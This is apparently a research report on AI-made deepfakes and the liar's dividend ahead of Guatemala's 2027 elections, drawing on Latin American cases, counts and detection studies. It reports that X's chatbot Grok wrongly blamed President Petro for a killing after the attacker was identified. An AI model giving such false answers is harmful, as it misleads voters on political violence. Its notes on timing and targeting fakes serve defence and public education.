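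On 27 November, eP Investiga's *Los retos del proceso electoral 2027 frente a la violencia* (2026) reported that the prosecutor's office had on 17 November condemned an armed attack that wounded one of its electoral-crimes prosecutors. It also reported that, after a series of murders in Zacapa, the government had declared a state of siege, which suspends some constitutional rights, there and in neighbouring Izabal.

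The TSE does not count these attacks as electoral violence. Quelvin Jiménez, the magistrate in charge of the court's security committee, told eP Investiga that the electoral process begins only with the official call to elections, and that nobody can be sure either man would have run for office. He added that violence around elections has fallen since the TSE began to use such committees in 2019. The political scientist Renzo Rosal objected that the committee copies its list of dangerous municipalities from the previous election, while the spread of organised crime could bring violence to new places. Rosal has the stronger argument, because a murder in October can keep people from registering as candidates in February.

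Acción Ciudadana is unlikely to disagree, since courts, party money and political killings are among the Mirador Electoral's concerns. Its supporters can also say that the dangers make each other worse. Hidden money pays for netcenters, and claims of fraud give prosecutors and judges a reason to intervene. A killing creates demand for rumours about who ordered it, so a fake confession by a supposed gunman would find a large audience in the days afterwards. Two days after Solórzano Foppa's death, President Arévalo asked people not to exploit it for electoral purposes and said that groups were trying to create fear and destabilise the country, according to Prensa Libre's *Arévalo pide no utilizar el asesinato de Juan Francisco Solórzano Foppa* (2026).

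The doubters are right that other dangers are larger. Twelve local politicians are dead, and no deepfake is known to have changed a Guatemalan vote. This should decide where the state spends its money and its investigators' time. It is less useful for deciding what to tell voters, because they can choose not to forward a voice message but cannot protect a councillor or overrule a judge.

### The liar's dividend

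Suppose someone records a candidate for mayor promising a drug trafficker the contract for the town's new road. The candidate falsely claims that AI made the recording, and he wins because enough voters believe him or stop caring. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a matter of probability, in which a denial is credible in proportion to how common people think fakes are. A voter who thinks that 5 in 100 damaging recordings of politicians are fake should, before considering anything else, give a candidate's denial a 5 per cent chance of being true. If a public campaign convinces her that half are fake, she should give the same denial an even chance, although the recording has not changed. Even an entirely accurate warning about deepfakes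 could therefore help a liar.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such lies work. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a false claim that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim emphasized that people cannot know what is true when so much false material is circulating. The other was meant to rally supporters by blaming political opponents.

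Two of the experiments compared written reports of the scandals with video. The table gives the change in support for the politician compared with when he or she said nothing. The changes are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. In this kind of research, 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Politician's false claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
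|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

False claims reduced opposition to the politician when people read about the scandal in a written report. In the 2021 experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response to the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a false claim. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. False claims mostly had no such effect when people saw the scandal on video. The one exception came just after the 2022 elections, when party feeling was high.

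Other results from the same experiments make the dividend look less alarming. Calling a story misinformation worked better than apologizing, but not significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make. The lies did not reduce general trust in the media compared with saying nothing. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain.

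For Guatemala, the biggest gap in the research is audio. Schiff and colleagues did not test audio without video, and leaked phone calls and voice messages are probably the most common form of damaging evidence there. Nobody knows whether voters would treat these recordings more like text or more like video.

Video may also be losing its advantage. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two US state politicians slurring a speech. Those who then read a claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at 4.4 or 4.1 out of 7, depending on the politician. Those who read an apology rated both at about 3. The false claim also made people more likely to think someone had manipulated the video. But a politician who apologises for being drunk admits that the video is real,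 and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. It therefore shows only that people rated the politicians higher after a false denial than after a confession, which is a weaker finding than the one Schiff and colleagues looked for.

Real audiences can be harder to fool. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case in Sudan in which a politician, Ardol, dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated. Most commenters rejected the excuse, partly because of his reputation and partly because they thought AI could not imitate the speakers' inside jokes and local jargon. The second reason will weaken as AI improves.

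Some people disbelieve genuine evidence without any prompting. In Barari and colleagues' second experiment, 20 per cent of Democrats believed that a real clip that embarrassed Barack Obama was authentic, compared with 50 per cent of Republicans. In the Irish study, a third of participants wrongly called a true story fake. Simon, Altay and Mercier warn that excessive alarm can reduce trust in accurate news and draw attention away from other harms of AI, such as fake sexual images of women. In Guatemala, such alarm could also encourage Congress to pass a broad law against false content, which a future attorney general could use against journalists or the TSE.

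The reply to this objection is that politicians will dismiss genuine recordings as fake whatever civic groups do. By 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes, Donald Trump was questioning the authenticity of a genuine tape of his remarks about women. If Acción Ciudadana kept quiet, Guatemalan candidates could still blame AI, and voters would be less prepared for deepfakes. People who follow advice to verify content may also discover that a recording a politician calls fake is genuine.

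This answer is persuasive only if the warning is accurate about how common fakes are. Under the probability model, a group gives a liar little help by publishing the fakes it has confirmed, with a count, but much more by publishing an alarming percentage without a count, like the 4,000 per cent figure.

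## What AI fakes did in recent Latin American elections

Latin American fact-checkers have begun to publish counts of AI-made disinformation, and the 4,000 per cent claim has no such count behind it. Chequeado's *El uso de la inteligencia artificial en las desinformaciones del 2024* (2025) compiles 217 items found in 2024 by 11 fact-checking organisations in nine countries, including Agencia Ocote in Guatemala. That is an average of fewer than two a month for each organisation.

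The largest group of items, 26.7 per cent, promoted scams, mostly false investments and useless medical treatments. Elections came second with 23 per cent, or about 50 items. Most concerned the US presidential election, followed by Venezuela's presidential election, Brazil's municipal elections and Bolivia's 2025 election. The 11 organisations therefore probably found fewer than 25 AI fakes about Latin American elections in a year.

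The election fakes mostly attacked candidates by inventing statements, events or allies. Fake images showed politicians in embarrassing situations, and cloned voices appeared in supposed leaks of private calls. The scam videos were mostly crude, with voices that did not sound like the person or lips that did not match the words. The study does not report how many items were images, videos or audio. It also does not give the total number of false items, with or without AI, that the organisations checked that year, so AI's share of disinformation remains unknown.

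The count is also too low. Mexico elected a president in June 2024 and two Mexican organisations took part in the study, yet it does not list that election among those the fakes were about, although other researchers documented several AI fakes there. Fact-checkers miss whatever stays in private groups, and they cannot check everything they do see. Martinetti, Slipczuk and Sohr (2024), in *Desinformación electoral*, explain that fact-checkers usually choose items that have spread widely or could do serious harm. They might never notice a cloned voice that reaches 3,000 people in one Guatemalan town. They may also leave out the best fakes, because they have no good reason to count a recording as AI if they cannot prove that software made it.

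### Newer counts from Brazil

The largest recent counts come from Brazil, which held a general election in October 2026. An observatory set up by Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab studied the months before the campaign, and Balduino (2026) reports its findings in *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório*. The fact-checking organisation Lupa then tracked AI content during the campaign in its VigIA project. Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) and Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) give Lupa's figures for the first 40 days, and The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) gives its total on the eve of the runoff.

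| Who counted | Where and when | What they counted | Items | Without an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chequeado and partners | Nine countries, 2024 | AI-made disinformation on any subject | 217 | Not given |
| Observatório IA nas Eleições | Brazil, 1 January to 16 August 2026 | AI-made political content | 413 | Nearly two-thirds |
| Lupa | Brazil, first 40 days of the 2026 campaign | AI-made election content | 920, including 554 deepfakes | About 60% |
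| Lupa | Brazil, 16 August to 24 October 2026 | AI-made election posts | 1,423 | 54% |

Differences in method explain at least part of the increase in the table from 217 items in nine countries in a year to 1,423 in one country in ten weeks. Chequeado counted only disinformation, while the Brazilian projects counted AI content whether or not it misled anyone. In the observatory's sample, 250 of the 413 items were satire meant to ridicule a politician. A team that looks for AI content will also find more of it than fact-checkers who come across it in their ordinary work.

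Lupa's two totals work out at about 23 items a day in the first 40 days and about 17 a day after that, so the pace did not rise as the runoff approached. Labelling seems to have improved. If Lupa counted the same way throughout, about 44 per cent of the later items had no label, compared with 60 per cent of the earlier ones.

Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports that researchers found 403 Brazilian electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356 per cent rise in 2026. More fakes probably explain part of the rise, but candidates also have more reason to complain now that Brazil restricts AI in campaigns. The count may also include cases in which the court found no deepfake.

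*De Colombia a Brasil* (Ríos Tobar, 2026) cites a report by the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, that found significant deepfake campaigns in 39 per cent of the elections it had monitored in 30 countries worldwide since late 2023. Guatemala should therefore expect some deepfakes in 2027, although most of the monitored elections had no campaign that the institute considered significant. The figure does not measure whether the campaigns changed votes.

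### Colombia, Mexico, Brazil and Venezuela in 2023 and 2024

In Colombia's regional elections of October 2023, someone used AI to make an audio clip in which Alejandro Éder, a candidate for mayor of Cali, seemed to talk about his past as a guerrilla. Martinetti and colleagues report that the people behind the smear paid for advertisements to spread the clip, along with false front pages announcing that the electoral authority had revoked his candidacy. Éder won the election. Guatemala's netcenters had used paid smears in much the same way a few months earlier, but without a cloned voice.

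The best-known Mexican fake was a fraudulent video from January 2024 that showed Claudia Sheinbaum, the leading presidential candidate, recommending an investment scheme. *Inteligencia artificial y elecciones* (Brito, 2025) says that Sheinbaum denounced it, but by then it was already on Instagram, YouTube and other networks. *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* (Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar video of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador that people had shared more than 2,000 times on Facebook when Reuters checked it. Other fakes were openly political. One showed Sheinbaum speaking Russian in front of communist symbols, and another showed her rival Xóchitl Gálvez with a flag whose emblem was the wrong way round. Sheinbaum won by 31 points, so it is very unlikely that any of these fakes decided the presidency.

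Two research institutions found 44 uses of AI in Mexico's local elections. More than 20,000 offices were up for election across the country that day, too many for anyone to watch every race closely. One of the 44 uses was an audio clip of a supposed conversation about the campaign between the mayor of Tijuana and a National Action Party candidate.

Audio caused fact-checkers the most trouble because it has no background objects or odd-looking hands to inspect. Martinetti and colleagues found that images and videos from the 2023 and 2024 elections were unsophisticated and easy to check, and that most deepfake videos were unconvincing satire. In a recording that circulated in Mexico, the politician Martí Batres seemed to discuss how his party, Morena, was choosing a candidate. Batres blamed AI. Martinetti and colleagues list the recording as an AI fake, but Becker Castellaro and colleagues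 report that experts could not tell whether it was genuine. Studies can therefore classify the same recording as either a deepfake or a possible case of the liar's dividend.

A similar dispute broke out in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza before the mayoral runoff of October 2024, over a recording in which the candidate André Fernandes seemed to endorse bribery and vote buying. Fernandes accused his opponent, Evandro Leitão, and Leitão's team of faking it, called a press conference and took the matter to the electoral court. Fact-checkers consulted experts, who could not tell whether it was fake. Leitão won by less than one percentage point. The recording may have lost Fernandes the election if it was fake, or his denial may have kept him enough votes to make the race close if it was genuine. This is the most worrying of the 2024 cases because the margin was small enough for either effect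 to matter and nobody could tell voters in time whether the recording was real.

Elsewhere in Brazil that year, much of the AI content was humorous. Tabata Amaral, who was preparing to run for mayor of São Paulo, put the incumbent's face on the character of Ken in a clip from the film *Barbie*. His party filed a complaint accusing her of breaking the rules on AI and of premature campaigning. She deleted the video and posted a cruder collage instead. Becker Castellaro and colleagues conclude that Brazilian campaigns used AI less than people had feared.

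The closest match to a forged election-night recording of a Guatemalan magistrate comes from Venezuela. After the July 2024 presidential election, a supposedly leaked call appeared to capture President Nicolás Maduro and Elvis Amoroso, the head of the electoral council, arranging the fraud. The Venezuelan fact-checker Cotejo rejected it in October. The fake probably changed few minds about the election, since the opposition had already published thousands of tally sheets that contradicted the official result. It may even have helped the government, which could point to one false piece of evidence among many genuine ones.

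Public tally sheets helped in Guatemala too. After the 2023 runoff, the official account of Sandra Torres's party shared an image of a tally sheet as proof of fraud. According to Martinetti and colleagues, a fact-checking alliance coordinated by Agencia Ocote found the original and showed that someone had altered the figures. A false document is fairly easy to expose when fact-checkers can compare it with a public original, but they have no original to compare with a faked private phone call.

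Becker Castellaro and colleagues think AI only slightly increased politicians' power to distort information in 2024. They argue that content may be the least important part of a disinformation campaign, and that it matters more who spreads it, which politicians are willing to use it and which communities want to believe it. Spending in Ecuador's 2025 presidential election fits this view. According to Brito, 26 Facebook accounts spent about 2.5 million dollars to promote content for or against the two main candidates. Cloning a voice costs almost nothing by comparison. Becker Castellaro and colleagues also expect AI's influence to grow as the tools improve, and the 2024 cases don't rule that out.

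### The Macri video of May 2025

The clearest Latin American example of a deepfake timed for the eve of a vote comes from Buenos Aires. Hours before the city's legislative election of 18 May 2025, a deepfake video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party, PRO, was withdrawing its candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and asking people to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party.

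Brito writes that trolls linked to the presidential palace spread the video and that accounts close to Milei repeated it. It circulated during the legal pause in campaigning before the vote. Macri denounced it as disinformation and electoral fraud.

Whoever made the video chose its message well. It contained no scandal that might make viewers suspicious, and neither did the hardest fake to spot in Barari and colleagues' experiment. It also targeted PRO voters, many of whom already sympathised with Milei and could easily switch to his side. Guatemalans could face the same trick in June 2027, when a small party's voters might readily believe that their candidate had stepped aside for a stronger ally.

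The video's effect on the result is unknown, and Brito does not say how many people saw it. Adorni came first with about 30 per cent of the vote, ahead of the centre-left candidate Leandro Santoro with about 27 per cent and Lospennato with about 16. To put Adorni in first place, the video would have had to move almost three percentage points from Lospennato to him, or about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have voted for her. That seems unlikely, since Macri himself was denying the message. But the city was electing legislators by proportional representation, so a much smaller shift might still have changed which party won a seat.

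A fake from Bolivia's 2025 presidential campaign was less precise. Someone manipulated conference footage of Senator Leonardo Loza, of the long-ruling Movement for Socialism, to make him seem to warn that protests would paralyse the country if the opposition won. The video spread mainly on TikTok and Facebook until AFP's fact-checkers exposed it as a montage. The opposition won, but the video may still have influenced voters, because a threat like this could frighten some and anger others.

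### Colombia and Peru in 2026

Before Colombia's 2026 presidential election, observers worried more about false claims of fraud than about AI fakes of candidates. In *Desinformación electoral en Colombia*, Ríos Tobar, Liendo and Vera (2026) treat false claims of fraud as a risk to the whole electoral system and AI as an emerging risk that worsens disinformation. They write that almost one in three national elections in Latin America between 2020 and 2024 led to a legal challenge, a boycott or a candidate's refusal to accept the result. They argue that these threats do real damage mainly when political and social actors choose to exploit them.

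Colombia was better prepared than Guatemala to answer a fake. In an April 2026 poll that Ríos Tobar and colleagues cite, 69.7 per cent of respondents had a favourable opinion of the Registraduría, the body that organises Colombia's elections. Guatemala's electoral tribunal, the TSE, is much less well regarded, so the same forged recording would probably do more harm there, even if no more people heard it.

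AI can also mislead voters without anyone making a fake. In June 2025 a gunman shot Miguel Uribe Turbay, a Colombian senator who was seeking the presidency, at a rally in Bogotá, and he died in August. According to Brito, people on X asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, who was responsible, and some of its answers blamed President Gustavo Petro, even after the authorities had identified the attacker. Guatemala has had political killings since then. If Guatemalans ask a chatbot who was responsible and it answers falsely, a count of deepfakes would not include that answer.

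In September 2026 Ríos Tobar wrote that mass disinformation, which AI makes easier to produce, had driven stories of fraud in that year's Latin American elections. Her article covers Peru, Colombia and Brazil. The claim is plausible, since a chatbot can write hundreds of versions of the same accusation in a few minutes. But Peru had a similar crisis before these tools existed. Becker Castellaro and colleagues describe how baseless doubts about the 2021 result led to days of protests. To attribute the 2026 fraud stories to AI, a researcher would have to show that they spread further, or convinced more people, than those of 2021.

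### Brazil in 2026 and Marroquín's claim

A month after President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defeated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro in Brazil's runoff on 25 October 2026, Marroquín claimed that people had misused AI there to deceive voters.

Brazil's electoral authorities require labels on AI content, but both monitoring projects found that most of the content they collected had none. Caniato (2026) reports in *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno* that Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro were the main targets of deepfakes. The observatory found that Flávio Bolsonaro and his party also led the improper use of AI before the campaign.

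Some of the content featured people who do not exist. La República's *Los influencers que moldean la elección de Brasil* (2026) reports that the same observatory identified 18 AI-generated avatars in the online political debate. Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*, describes avatars that posed as political analysts. An invented analyst has advantages over a cloned candidate because no real person will deny the words and the avatar can build an audience over months.

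It is much less clear how many voters these fakes deceived, because none of the counts measures whether voters believed them. About 60 per cent of the observatory's items were satire, and a voter can laugh at an unlabelled video of Lula in a ridiculous costume without believing it. Such a video breaks the labelling rule even if it deceives no one. Marroquín is therefore right about misuse and probably right that some people meant to deceive, but the Brazilian figures do not show that they deceived enough voters to matter.

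The dispute after the vote did not depend on a deepfake. Capoccia reports that Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would seek to annul the runoff, objecting in particular to a Supreme Court decision to keep polling stations open longer. A document presented as an independent expert report then circulated, attributing 1.8 million votes to the extra time. Girotto (2026), in *Relatório aponta fraude nas eleições, mas distorce dados do TSE*, found that official data showed only 34,393 records after 5 p.m., about one-fiftieth of that figure. For someone who wants to overturn a result, a table of false numbers may be more useful than a fake voice, because a lawyer can attach it to a petition as analysis. Those who disputed Guatemala's 2023 result also relied on documents and technical claims.

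### Why an effect on votes is hard to show

People most often cite a case from Slovakia as proof that a deepfake can change an election. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake. The law restricted campaigning and media coverage in those last two days, which made the recording harder to answer. Šimečka's party lost by five points to Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico.

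Many commentators concluded that AI-made disinformation was already affecting election results. Hernandez (2024) made this claim in *Inteligencia artificial, elecciones, medios y desinformación*, citing Slovakia. Hernandez also imagined a worse case, in which a false voice message goes out on the morning before a vote and reaches half a million phones by mid-afternoon.

*Beyond the deepfake hype* later challenged the claim that the recording swung the election. It argued that many Slovaks were already receptive to pro-Russian disinformation and that politicians and encrypted messaging apps played an important part in spreading it. The recording may have swayed some voters, but there were other reasons for Smer's win.

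Opinion polls cannot show whether the recording changed the result. Pollsters who questioned Slovak voters on election day, after the recording had circulated, still put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, and they got the gap between the two parties wrong by several points. An error that large could easily hide a recording's effect or be mistaken for one. Becker Castellaro and colleagues expect the same difficulty in Latin America, where they think it will nearly always be close to impossible to prove that AI changed an election.

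A fake changes a candidate's share of the vote by roughly the share of voters who heard it multiplied by the net share of those voters who changed their vote because of it. Suppose one voter in ten hears a false recording of a candidate, and she loses the support of five in every hundred of them as a result. Her overall share falls by half a percentage point. That could decide a close race, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 or 2,000 people would not detect it. If she has about half the vote, a survey would need nearly 9,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the five-point difference between voters who heard the recording and those who did not.

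Even a survey that large could overstate the recording's effect. A person in a WhatsApp group full of the candidate's opponents is more likely to receive the recording, and was probably never going to vote for her. If researchers compare those who heard it with those who did not, they will blame the recording for a difference that existed beforehand.

Measuring the effect properly would take three kinds of data:

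- **Exposure.** Researchers need to know who saw or heard the fake, and when. Platforms can supply views of public posts, but for private groups someone has to ask voters. People often misremember, so the survey should also ask about an invented fake that never circulated. If 8 per cent claim to have heard that one, the figure for the real fake is probably too high as well.
- **Belief.** The survey should ask whether people thought the recording was genuine when they first heard it, and whether they later came across a denial.
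- **A comparison group.** The best practical method is to interview the same voters before and after the fake appears, and compare changes among those who heard it with changes among similar voters who did not. Without the first interview, it is too late to find out how people had planned to vote.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet in Guatemala, because researchers would have to recruit voters months before June 2027 without knowing whether a serious fake would appear or whom it would target. Mayoral races are even harder to study, because a town may have too few voters for a reliable survey.

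If prosecutors rely on a forged recording to request a search warrant, or a judge cites one to halt certification of the vote count, the court file will show what role it played. Researchers could then establish its effect on the election without surveying voters.

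## Whether citizens can identify and verify fakes

No copy of Acción Ciudadana's individual recommendations has been found. Prensa Libre reported three aims: to identify misleading content, verify it and avoid amplifying it. These aims can still be tested, with a similar guide from Ecuador as a comparison.

The evidence suggests that people are poor at identifying fakes from the clip itself, but can often verify a clip by checking what other sources say if they have time and a good connection. It also suggests that they can avoid amplifying a fake by not forwarding it, even when they have no idea whether the clip is real.

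### A comparable guide from Ecuador

The fact-checking organisation Ecuador Chequea published a short guide for the public in 2026, *La inteligencia artificial en la desinformación*. Acción Ciudadana's list may differ from it, but the Ecuadorian advice fits the same three aims:

- **Identifying.** Be wary if the content has no clear origin, sets out to shock or appears only on dubious accounts. Look for odd details such as deformed hands, stiff gestures, changing light or a voice that is too uniform.
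- **Verifying.** Find out which account posted it first. Look for a complete version of the video, and check whether the person really made the statement and whether reliable media or fact-checkers have confirmed or denied it.
- **Not amplifying.** Pause before sharing anything startling. If you can't say where it came from and who confirmed it, don't share it yet.

Only the check for odd details requires people to examine the clip for flaws. The guide also tells readers to distrust content that looks too perfect. This is a problem because someone who treats both flaws and their absence as warning signs can suspect anything. Ecuador Chequea seems aware of this, since it adds that people should not assume everything is manipulated.

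The guide's advice to check where content came from is more useful. One of its examples is a fake video, carrying the logos of the magazine Vistazo, in which Diana Salazar, Ecuador's former attorney general, seemed to call for a "No" vote in a referendum. A voter could have looked for the story on Vistazo's own site without examining her lip movements.

### How well people detect fakes

In 2024 Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found that people correctly told real media from fake 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites this result and adds that people did best with audio, at 62 per cent. The fakes in those studies are now at least two years old.

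Müller and Choong tested newer fake voices with an online game in which players heard a clip, replayed it as often as they liked, and decided whether it was real. About half the clips were genuine and the rest came from 138 voice-generation systems. The 1,768 players caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, about the same as in a similar game in 2021, but that average includes older systems whose fakes are easy to recognise. Players caught only 61.3 per cent of the fakes from commercial services, the ones a campaign could most easily buy.

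Players recognised 72.7 per cent of genuine recordings in 2021 but only 64.1 per cent in 2026. Müller and Choong think people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. That is plausible, but some of the genuine clips came from a newer collection, which may explain part of the drop. The players were volunteers, all the clips were in English, and Müller works partly for Resemble AI, a company that sells voice technology.

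Being busy may make little difference to how well people detect cloned voices. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), people judged cloned voices correctly 68 per cent of the time with no other task and 66 per cent with a second task. They reached 75 per cent when a video played alongside the voice, but a forwarded voice note has no video.

The results are worse for silent video. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 short clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Viewers caught 79 per cent of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. They took the other 57 per cent of the Veo clips for real footage, close to the 64 per cent of real clips that they judged to be real.

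A larger test had a similar result. Xue, Qian and colleagues (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026) showed 973 American adults silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a video was real or AI-generated 62.5 per cent of the time.

Other researchers report higher scores. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people judged 76 per cent of videos correctly. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video was the named person and were right 81 per cent of the time. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) reports 88 per cent for hearing people but 76 per cent for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Advice about listening for strange voices would not help the second group much.

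| Study | What people judged | Fakes caught | Genuine clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | Voices, in English | 71% | 64% |
| *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* | Voices, with a video alongside | 71% | 78% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent clips made from text, and real footage | 43% | 64% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake and real videos | 72% | 79% |
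| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | Whether the speaker was the named person | 73% | 88% |

Detection scores vary mainly because some fakes are harder to spot than others. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier video experiments in which accuracy ranged from 58 to 89 per cent. In one study it cites, people caught 71 per cent of the easy deepfakes and 25 per cent of the very difficult ones. An average over many fakes therefore understates the risk to voters, because someone who wants to ruin a candidate can make ten versions and post only the most convincing one.

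Voters have an advantage over most of these participants because they often know the person being imitated. A neighbour may notice a word in a recording that the candidate for mayor never uses. But knowing the person's voice is a weak defence. In an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, cited by Sarfraz and colleagues, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person about 80 per cent of the time.

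### Confidence and practice

People who are bad at spotting fakes would do less damage if they knew it. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were as confident in their judgments of deepfakes as in their judgments of real videos, although they misjudged the deepfakes more often.

Xue and colleagues found that the average participant expected before the test to get 62 per cent right, which was almost exactly the actual score. But participants overestimated their ranking against other Americans by about 13 percentile points. Those who were more confident in individual judgments than their results justified were more willing to share the videos and more inclined to think a person had filmed them. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were also more overconfident. These are correlations, so they don't prove that confidence causes sharing. They are still a reason to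 worry that any list of telltale signs could make readers more confident without making them more accurate.

Practice makes people slightly better at spotting fakes. Müller and Choong's players, who were shown the answer after each round, were right 67 per cent of the time in their first five rounds and 71 per cent after more than 15. They stopped improving after about 20 rounds. In an earlier experiment with English and Mandarin speech, reported in *Warning* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues found that playing people examples of deepfakes beforehand made almost no difference.

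In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 participants 40 videos, told them after each answer whether the video was real, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 68.0 per cent, and from 59.5 to 68.2 per cent with a second set of videos. This was more help than any leaflet could give, yet participants still got almost a third of the videos wrong the second time, even though the fakes were older ones. They missed fewer fakes than before but mistook real videos for fakes just as often.

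### Why suspicion misfires

Most experiments show people about as many fakes as genuine clips. In an election campaign, most clips are genuine, so a moderate error rate does much more harm.

Suppose 1,000 political clips circulate in a town, 20 of them fake, and people judge 60 per cent of each kind correctly. They flag 12 of the fakes and miss the other 8, but they also flag 392 of the 980 genuine clips. Only 3 per cent of the 404 clips they flag are fake. Even if people judged 90 per cent of each kind correctly, they would flag 18 fakes and 98 genuine clips, so more than four in five of the clips they flagged would be genuine. This mistaken doubt also adds to the liar's dividend, because a dishonest politician can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake when many listeners already distrust it.

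The same calculation works with odds. A listener's suspicion multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by the share of fakes that people flag divided by the share of genuine clips they flag:

odds after listening = odds before listening × (0.6 ÷ 0.4)

A voter's suspicion therefore raises the odds that a clip is fake by half. If 20 clips in 1,000 are fake, the chance rises only from 2 to about 3 per cent. But if the clip is an anonymous recording that damages a candidate two days before the vote, and half of all such recordings are fake, the same suspicion raises the chance from 50 to 60 per cent. Nearly all the difference between 3 and 60 per cent comes from the circumstances, so a voter learns more by asking where a recording came from and why it appeared now than by playing it again.

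### Ways to verify a clip

Lateral reading means leaving a piece of content and checking it and its origin against independent sources. The term comes from research at Stanford by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where an official-looking name or logo often misled them. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site, and reached better conclusions in less time. People can learn to read this way. In a later trial by Wineburg and colleagues with 499 American high-school students, those who took six lessons improved more than those who did not.

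Lateral reading fails when nobody reliable has written about the subject yet. In five experiments reported in 2024, Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. This is a serious risk in Guatemala, where a voter who looked up a netcenter's story in 2023 could have found apparent confirmation on the netcenter's own imitation news pages.

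Reverse image search lets a person submit a picture and see where else it has appeared. It works very well against simple fakes. For example, searching with a still from old footage of burning ballot boxes may turn up the original report and its date. But a newly generated AI image has no earlier copy to find, and the method doesn't work on voice recordings.

Professional fact-checkers can call the candidate, compare a document with the original and consult forensic experts, which a voter can't do. But this takes time, and sometimes even the experts can't tell whether something is fake, as with the recording of André Fernandes in Fortaleza.

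Software detects fakes better than people do, at least in tests. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time overall, but only about 84 per cent of the time on voices from two newer kinds of system. If a detector judged 94.5 per cent of each kind of clip correctly in the imaginary town, it would flag 19 of the 20 fakes and 54 genuine clips, so nearly three in four of its alarms would be false. Mai and colleagues found that detectors separated real speech from fake perfectly when the test speech resembled their training data, but often labelled genuine speech as fake when it did not. A compressed WhatsApp recording of a Guatemalan mayor may well be unlike the training data.

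Provenance labels record how a file was made, so people don't have to guess. Some cameras and AI programs attach a signed record to the file, and some AI companies hide a watermark in the picture or sound, as Google does with Veo 3. A label is useful evidence, but its absence means little, because screenshots and messaging apps can remove an attached record and a forger can choose software that adds none. Voters who get used to labels may also start to mistake unlabelled fakes for genuine footage.

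*Sin engaños* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reports that TikTok introduced a tool that lets users check whether AI made a piece of content. Because the tool was built for TikTok, it is unlikely to help with a voice note on WhatsApp. Voters also want to know whether the content is true, which the tool does not check.

### A voice note on the night before the vote

Imagine Ana, a shopkeeper in a highland town, plans to vote for Tomás in the mayoral election. On Saturday night, a voice note reaches her family's WhatsApp group. A voice that sounds like Tomás's says he is withdrawing because he fears for his children, and asks his supporters to vote for the current mayor. WhatsApp marks the message as forwarded many times. The uncle who posted it got it from a friend.

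Ana plays the recording twice and it sounds like Tomás. This is weak evidence that it's him, because a good clone would also sound like him. She notices no strange pauses, but phone recordings are often rough, so she couldn't tell from a pause whether the recording was fake.

She looks at his Facebook page. The last post is from Friday, when the legal campaign ended, so his silence is no evidence either way. She searches for his name and the word "withdraws". The only relevant result is a page with a newspaper-like name, which has posted the same voice note. A detection website might accept the recording, but uploading it would use her data, and she would not know what to do with a result of "68 per cent likely AI". The national fact-checkers are busy with the presidential race.

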